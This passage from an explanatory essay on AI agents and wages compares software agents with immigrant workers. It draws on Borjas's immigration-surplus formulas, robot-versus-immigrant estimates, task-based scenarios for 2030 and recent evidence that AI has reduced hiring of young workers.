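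He also found that economists tend to assume, mistakenly, that more capital must help workers if it complements them at all, when capital also has other uses. Suppose the economy has fully automated factories alongside workplaces that combine people and equipment. As the automated factories become more productive, investors move money into them and away from equipment for human workers, until the equipment that remains earns an equally high return. If capital's exponent in the human workplaces is 0.4, doubling the productivity of the automated factories lowers the wage by 37 percent. Technology that helps human workers would have to improve about two-thirds as fast to keep wages steady. *Wages under superintelligence*, a blog post, considers the extreme case and argues that an AI that gets more from every machine than people can would outbid them for all the equipment and leave them to work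 without any, however much capital the economy accumulated.

The average can also hide large losses, because people cannot easily change their skills. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) presents a model in which workers who complement AI gain while AI spreads, and workers whom it can replace see their wages fall. Trammell noted that if most people were replaceable, automation could cut nearly everyone's pay even when it complemented labor as a whole.

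Barnett commented that Trammell's conditions were almost exactly his own. The two men differ more on which conditions are likely. Trammell considered constant returns a reasonable approximation for economies not too different from today's, because only a small share of income goes to natural resources. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he wrote that wages rise after full automation in the most straightforward models, much as Italians earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world. He still thought wages could fall to zero. One reason is that people have limited time and might not spend it on a human performance, even a free one, if machines offered something far better.

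### Counting robots as immigrants

Borjas, whose Mariel study started the dispute over Miami's dropouts, had already applied the methods of immigration research to machines. In *From Immigrants to Robots*, Borjas and Freeman (2019) treated industrial robots as a labor supply shock and compared them with immigrants who entered the same industries. They matched robot shipments to survey records of 19.5 million workers to test whether wages and employment fell more in industries that added more robots. Their robot data cover 1996 to 2016, but the main comparisons begin in 2004, when detailed figures for US industries became available.

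Firms buy robots when wages are high, so a simple comparison would mislead, as it would with immigrants' choice of cities. To isolate the change in supply, Borjas and Freeman used robot shipments to the same industries in Germany and Japan, which should reflect improvements in the technology more than conditions in American factories. For immigrants, they used where people of each nationality had worked in 1970 to predict where newcomers of that nationality would work.

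One more robot for every 100 workers lowered the hourly wages of US-born workers by about 1.2 percent. An increase of one percentage point in immigrants' share of the workforce lowered those wages by about 0.4 percent, in line with Borjas's earlier estimates for immigration. Employment fell by about 2.5 workers per robot. Borjas and Freeman concluded that adding a robot reduces wages and employment as much as adding two to three workers does, or three to four for groups such as the less educated. Robots raised the wages of college graduates, which suggests that robots complement them.

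The study treats each industry in each state as a separate labor market. If a welder loses a job at a car plant and finds one in a hospital, the study records the loss but misses the gain. Trammell and Barnett would both expect wages to fall in an industry that adopts many robots, so the result cannot settle their disagreement about the economy as a whole. There were also too few robots to have much effect nationally. In 2016 there were about 12 for every 100 workers in the car industry and almost none in construction.

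The figure of two to three workers does not apply to software. About 90 percent of industrial robots went to manufacturers, and Borjas and Freeman had no data on programs that do office work. A robot that welds car doors takes up space on a factory floor, costs $100,000 to $150,000 with its fittings, and does one sort of job until someone rebuilds or reprograms it. An operator can start another copy of an agent wherever there are spare chips, or run fewer copies faster, so there is no standard "one agent" to compare with one robot.

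Direct evidence of AI's effect on wages is still thin, and some of it concerns hiring more than pay. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records and found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, with little change in pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), an investment firm's study, instead found slower wage growth where people use AI heavily and no detectable effect on employment. An October 2026 analysis by the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear effect on employment, according to *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026). Models that assume every worker finds a job at some wage can miss the effect on hiring. In the simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), AI adds 7.2 percentage points to unemployment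 if customers buy only slightly more when prices fall, and almost nothing if they buy much more.

### The assumptions that divide the two sides

How fast capital grows relative to AI labor matters most in the early years. Suppose AI already does most of the work, so that total labor doubles every year, while other capital grows by 10 percent. With exponents of 0.6 on labor and 0.4 on capital, wages fall by about 21 percent a year unless productivity rises by 27 percent a year. The effect is smaller while AI does little of the work. If AI supplies 1 percent of all labor, doubling it adds 1 percent to the total, so several years could pass before the same growth rate noticeably lowered wages.

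That calculation assumes that AI and human workers are perfect substitutes, and relaxing the assumption can reverse the result. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another, and is infinite for perfect substitutes. According to *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI raises wages if this elasticity is below about 3. With the exponents used here, the threshold is 2.5. If the combined labor of people and AI rises tenfold while capital stays fixed, human wages fall by 60 percent with perfect substitutes and by 37 percent with an elasticity of 5, but rise by 26 percent with an elasticity of 2. Tabarrok cites estimates of just under 2 for the elasticity between workers with and without a college degree. If AI were no closer a substitute for people than graduates are for non-graduates, an influx would raise the average wage even before capital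 grew. Nobody has measured the elasticity for AI that can do all human work, and it would probably rise as AI and robots learned the tasks that people still do better.

Whether technology improves fast enough to offset scarce inputs matters mostly in the long run. Mining accounts for only 1.2 percent of US output. If fixed resources had a 1 percent share instead of the 10 percent in the table, each doubling of labor and capital would lower wages by only 0.7 percent, and a modest improvement in technology would offset that. But the share could grow if AI firms bid up the price of land and electricity and find no good replacement. Technology would then have to improve faster to keep wages where they are.

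## How software workers differ from migrants

In Barnett's model, an influx of workers has the same effect on an existing worker's wage whether the newcomers are people or AI agents. But a migrant cook earns a wage and spends much of it locally, while the income from an agent's work goes to the agent's owner.

### Who collects the newcomers' pay

Borjas (1995), in *The Economic Benefits from Immigration*, worked out how an influx divides income between existing workers, owners of capital and newcomers. He assumed that existing residents own all the capital, that the amount of capital is fixed, and that migrants are perfect substitutes for existing workers. Let s be the labor share, e the wage elasticity and m the newcomers' share of the workforce. If s is 0.6, e is −0.4 and m is 0.1, wages fall by about 4 percent, and his formulas give these results:

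| Group | Formula | Percent of output |
|---|---|---|
| Existing workers | s × e × m × (1 − m) | −2.16 |
| Owners of capital | −s × e × m × (1 − m/2) | +2.28 |
| All existing residents | −½ × s × e × m² | +0.12 |
| Newcomers' pay | s × m | 6 |

The residents' combined gain of 0.12 percent is called the immigration surplus. It arises because employers pay every newcomer what the last one hired adds to output, although the earlier ones added slightly more. If the influx did not lower wages, the newcomers would be paid everything they added and the surplus would be zero. In this model, therefore, residents as a group gain only if existing workers lose. Borjas estimated that the United States, then a $7 trillion economy, had a surplus of about $7 billion a year, while existing workers lost $133 billion.

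The immigration surplus of 0.12 percent of output excludes the 6 percent that newcomers earn, because that money goes to the migrants. If the newcomers are AI agents, it goes to the owners of the models, chips and power plants. Those owners are existing people, so humanity's gain is closer to 6 percent of output than to 0.12 percent, minus the cost of building and running the agents. A country that rents its agents from foreign firms sends much of this gain abroad.

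The formulas are approximations that work for small influxes. For large ones, the exact figures come from the production function used for Barnett's model, with exponents of 0.6 on labor and 0.4 on a fixed stock of capital. Here they are for an economy that starts with $100 of output:

| | No newcomers | One newcomer per existing worker | Nine newcomers per existing worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing workers' pay | $60.0 | $45.5 | $23.9 |
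| Income from existing capital | $40.0 | $60.6 | $159.2 |
| Newcomers' pay | $0 | $45.5 | $215.0 |
| Total output | $100.0 | $151.6 | $398.1 |

If the newcomers in the last column were migrants, the $215 would be spread over nine-tenths of the workforce. If they are agents, the owners of AI receive it, and the existing workers' share of output drops from 60 percent to 6 percent. A worker whose pension fund holds shares in chipmakers gets some of it back, but a worker without savings gets none.

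Agents would also affect government budgets. Borjas cites estimates of migrants' net effect on US public finances that range from a gain of $27 billion a year to a loss of more than $40 billion, so the uncertainty is much larger than the immigration surplus. An agent needs no school or hospital but pays no income tax, so its effect on public finances depends on how governments tax its owner.

### Where the money is spent

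Migrants are customers as well as workers. Bodvarsson, Van den Berg and Lewer (2008), in *Measuring Immigration's Effects on Labor Demand*, argued that this helps explain why the Mariel boatlift did so little visible harm to wages. A Cuban who took a job in a Miami grocery competed with other shop workers but also bought groceries. They combined data on workers in nine retail labor markets with data on consumer spending in Miami and four comparison cities. Their model separately estimates how the influx affected existing workers' pay by changing immigrants' earnings and by changing retail sales per person.

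A study of Miami retail found strong evidence that the migrants' spending raised demand for labor. Such an effect should be easiest to find in retail, so the result may overstate the effect on the city as a whole. Miami's drug trade was also bringing in cash during those years, and some of it may have been spent in the shops.

Unlike migrants, AI agents don't buy goods and services for themselves. When an insurer replaces a claims handler with an agent, part of the handler's former salary becomes income for AI companies and their suppliers, and part may become profit for the insurer or lower premiums for its customers. Whoever receives the money can spend it. Bodvarsson and colleagues count distributed profits as part of local income, so in their model a shareholder's dividend supports local jobs just as a wage does, if the shareholder spends it locally.

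Investment can also fill the gap in spending. A company that puts its AI revenue into data centers hires electricians and builders, though much of the money goes to chip factories in other countries. Demand falls short if the owners save more than others want to borrow and invest, and a central bank can try to prevent this by lowering interest rates. Even if total spending doesn't fall, the new jobs may be in different places. A town that loses a call center gains little from a data center a thousand miles away, whereas migrants usually spend much of their pay where they work.

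### A worker that factories can make

A country that wants another surgeon has to raise and train one, or attract one from abroad. But once a developer has trained a model to do a job, running another copy takes only computing power, so Epoch AI could estimate the number of agents from shipments of memory chips.

Steven Byrnes, in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, argues that the usual distinction between labor and capital misleads people about AI that can do everything a person can. Economists expect a growing population to find new things to do, so that labor keeps its value. They also expect factories to make more of a product when demand for it rises, which brings its price down. Such an AI would be both labor and a manufactured product. If there is always more valuable work for it to do, and factories can always make more of it, its numbers should keep growing as long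 as its work sells for more than it costs. Immigration does not work this way, because higher pay attracts migrants from a limited population and does not quickly create new adults.

Human wages depend mainly on what it costs for agents to do the same work, as in Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI. Suppose it takes two units of computing power to do a translator's job, and each unit could earn $10 an hour elsewhere. The translator then earns $20 an hour. If the economy has 100 such workers and 200 units of computing power, the workers receive half of all income. If computing power grows to 19,800 units, each worker still earns $20 an hour, but the workers' share of income falls to 1 percent, and it approaches zero as computing power keeps growing.

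Restrepo concludes that average wages would be higher than before AGI, but the translator's wage could still fall. If engineers halve the computing power needed for translation alone, the wage drops from $20 to about $10. If they halve the requirement for every job, each unit of computing power produces twice as much and is worth twice as much, so the wage stays at $20. Some work, perhaps in the arts or hospitality, may remain entirely human, but only because people do it for less than automating it would cost. The model assumes that output can grow in proportion to computing power, without being limited by a shortage of land.

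Living costs limit how far migrants' wages can fall, because someone who cannot cover food and rent will leave or never come. Barnett pointed out that this limit does not apply to AI. Once an owner has bought the chips, an agent is worth running whenever its work earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost.

### Tasks instead of workers

A migrant who arrives as a cook can also drive a van, look after a child or stack shelves, whereas an agent may write better software than most programmers but be unable to do any of these other jobs. Counting agents as additional people in the workforce hides this unevenness, so some economists prefer to treat AI as capital that takes over particular tasks.

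*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, divides the economy into tasks. In its model, firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Tasks complement each other, so cheaper contract review raises demand for the work around it. AI directly affects only "cognitive" occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of US workers. People who lose those jobs have to look for others, and changing occupation is slow.

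The results depend mainly on how many tasks AI can do, how widely firms use it, how much it raises productivity, and how often it replaces a person instead of helping one. In the extreme scenario, AI affects 30 percent of all tasks by 2030, or roughly half of cognitive work. It more than doubles productivity on those tasks, does 90 percent of the affected work without a person, and creates no new tasks for people.

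| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios. The extreme column shows what would follow from its assumptions and is not a forecast for 2030.

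In that scenario, electricians and care workers gain from AI as waiters gain from an influx of cooks. Total labor income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, since workers receive 45 percent of an economy that is about a third larger. Almost all the extra output goes to owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined, could restore cognitive workers' lost income and still leave everyone else, taken together, more than 20 percent better off.

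The effect on wages also depends on how strongly the supply of capital responds to higher returns. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.7 percent higher than it would be without AI. If the supply of capital responds only a third as strongly, the average wage is 9.2 percent lower than without AI. If investors supply as much capital as firms want at the usual return, it is 30 percent higher.

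The model omits several things that could make the outcome worse. It excludes rapid progress in robotics, which could affect the occupations whose wages rise. It also leaves out the job losses that could follow when laid-off workers spend less, so it cannot show what happens if AI owners fail to replace that demand. In the model, a displaced programmer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, although in practice learning the trade would take years.

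The task approach suits the AI agents of 2026 better than a headcount does, because their abilities vary by task. Its advantage shrinks as AI learns more tasks, and if AI could do all of them, every occupation would face direct competition. Economists would then return to the disagreement between Barnett and Trammell.

### Work that arrives without the worker

In some ways, agents resemble foreign competitors more than migrants. The economist Richard Baldwin uses the word "telemigrants" for people who live in one country and work online for an office in another. Like an agent, a telemigrant doesn't need housing or buy lunch in the employer's city. But unlike an agent, a telemigrant has to earn a living and can fill only one full-time job.

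The best-known case of foreign competition is the "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports into the United States in the 1990s and 2000s. Economists had expected it to lower some workers' relative pay, but were surprised that so many people stopped working altogether and that some towns were still struggling two decades later. Adam Ozimek, chief economist at the Economic Innovation Group, argues in the think tank's podcast episode *AI Shock vs the China Shock* (2026) that this surprise has made experts too pessimistic about AI.

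Ozimek and his colleagues studied the roughly 6 million workers whose industries faced the most import competition. About 60 percent of them had no education beyond high school, and many lived in places with few college graduates. The least skilled third bore the lasting losses. More skilled workers also lost jobs, but they moved to other industries or cities and recovered their earnings. Raleigh and San Jose were among the places most exposed to Chinese imports, and both did well. If AI mainly affects educated people in cities like these, Ozimek's argument implies they should cope better than furniture workers did.

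The weakness of this argument is that educated workers recovered by moving into jobs that Chinese factories could not replace. An engineer leaving an electronics plant could join a software firm or a bank, but agents may compete for work at all three at the same time. Korinek and colleagues report that unemployed managers and professionals find their next job outside the cognitive occupations only 10 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for sales and office workers. Education may help people less when agents compete for the jobs that require it.

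### Hiring has changed more than pay

So far, the clearest signs of AI's effect on work are in hiring. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) studied job advertisements from 1,784 listed US companies in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*. They estimated each company's exposure to agents from its share price, counting a company as highly exposed if its shares tended to rise in weeks when agent use grew quickly, after allowing for movements in the whole market. The usage data came from OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to hundreds of AI models.

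Companies with one standard deviation more exposure, a typical gap between firms, had 2.11 percent lower growth in job postings over the next six months. That is about 42 fewer postings for the average company in the sample, which advertises about 2,000 jobs in that time. In a separate test, after Anthropic released the coding agent Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025, postings grew 4.73 percent less over six months for each standard deviation of exposure. Exposure had made no significant difference before the release. When Borri and colleagues also accounted for exposure to AI in general, the shortfall was about 4.5 percent for non-senior jobs and close to zero for senior ones.

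Share prices reflect everything investors believe about a company, so this is an indirect way to measure exposure. Some results also fit poorly with the idea that agents are replacing workers. The drop was largest in health care and small in high technology, and it was not reliably larger in occupations that other researchers rate as most exposed to AI. The sample covers only 18 percent of US job postings, all from listed companies, and a posting doesn't always lead to a hire.

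*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson et al., August 2026) updates an earlier study of young workers with payroll records through June 2026. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10 percent in less exposed ones. Employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, up from 15 percent a year earlier. The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and base pay changed little.

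Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences began before generative AI was widely used. It is also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. But it remains when they exclude technology companies, and the declines are concentrated where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it.

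Immigration research mostly measures how an influx affects the wages of people who already have jobs. If employers respond to agents by hiring fewer beginners, those wages may hardly change, and the average advertised salary can even rise. Suppose a company advertises 80 senior jobs at $120,000 and 20 junior jobs at $60,000, for an average of $108,000. If it cuts the junior jobs to 10, the average rises by about 5 percent even though no job pays more. Borri and colleagues found no fall in advertised wages, but they averaged salaries across all of a company's postings, so a shift toward senior jobs could hide a modest decline in pay for individual jobs.

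Wages may also respond late. Korinek and colleagues reran their extreme scenario with different assumptions about how quickly pay adjusts. If it adjusts immediately, cognitive wages are 42 percent lower than without AI, and 2.6 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. If it adjusts very slowly, cognitive wages are 2.8 percent higher than without AI, and 24 percent of the workers are unemployed. A study of wages alone would show a large loss in the first case and a small gain in the second, even though AI's capabilities and use are the same in both.

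The same applies to the young workers in the payroll data. If their employment is 19 percent lower than it would otherwise have been and their pay is unchanged, their total earnings from those occupations are also 19 percent lower, even though a wage elasticity calculated from their pay would be zero.
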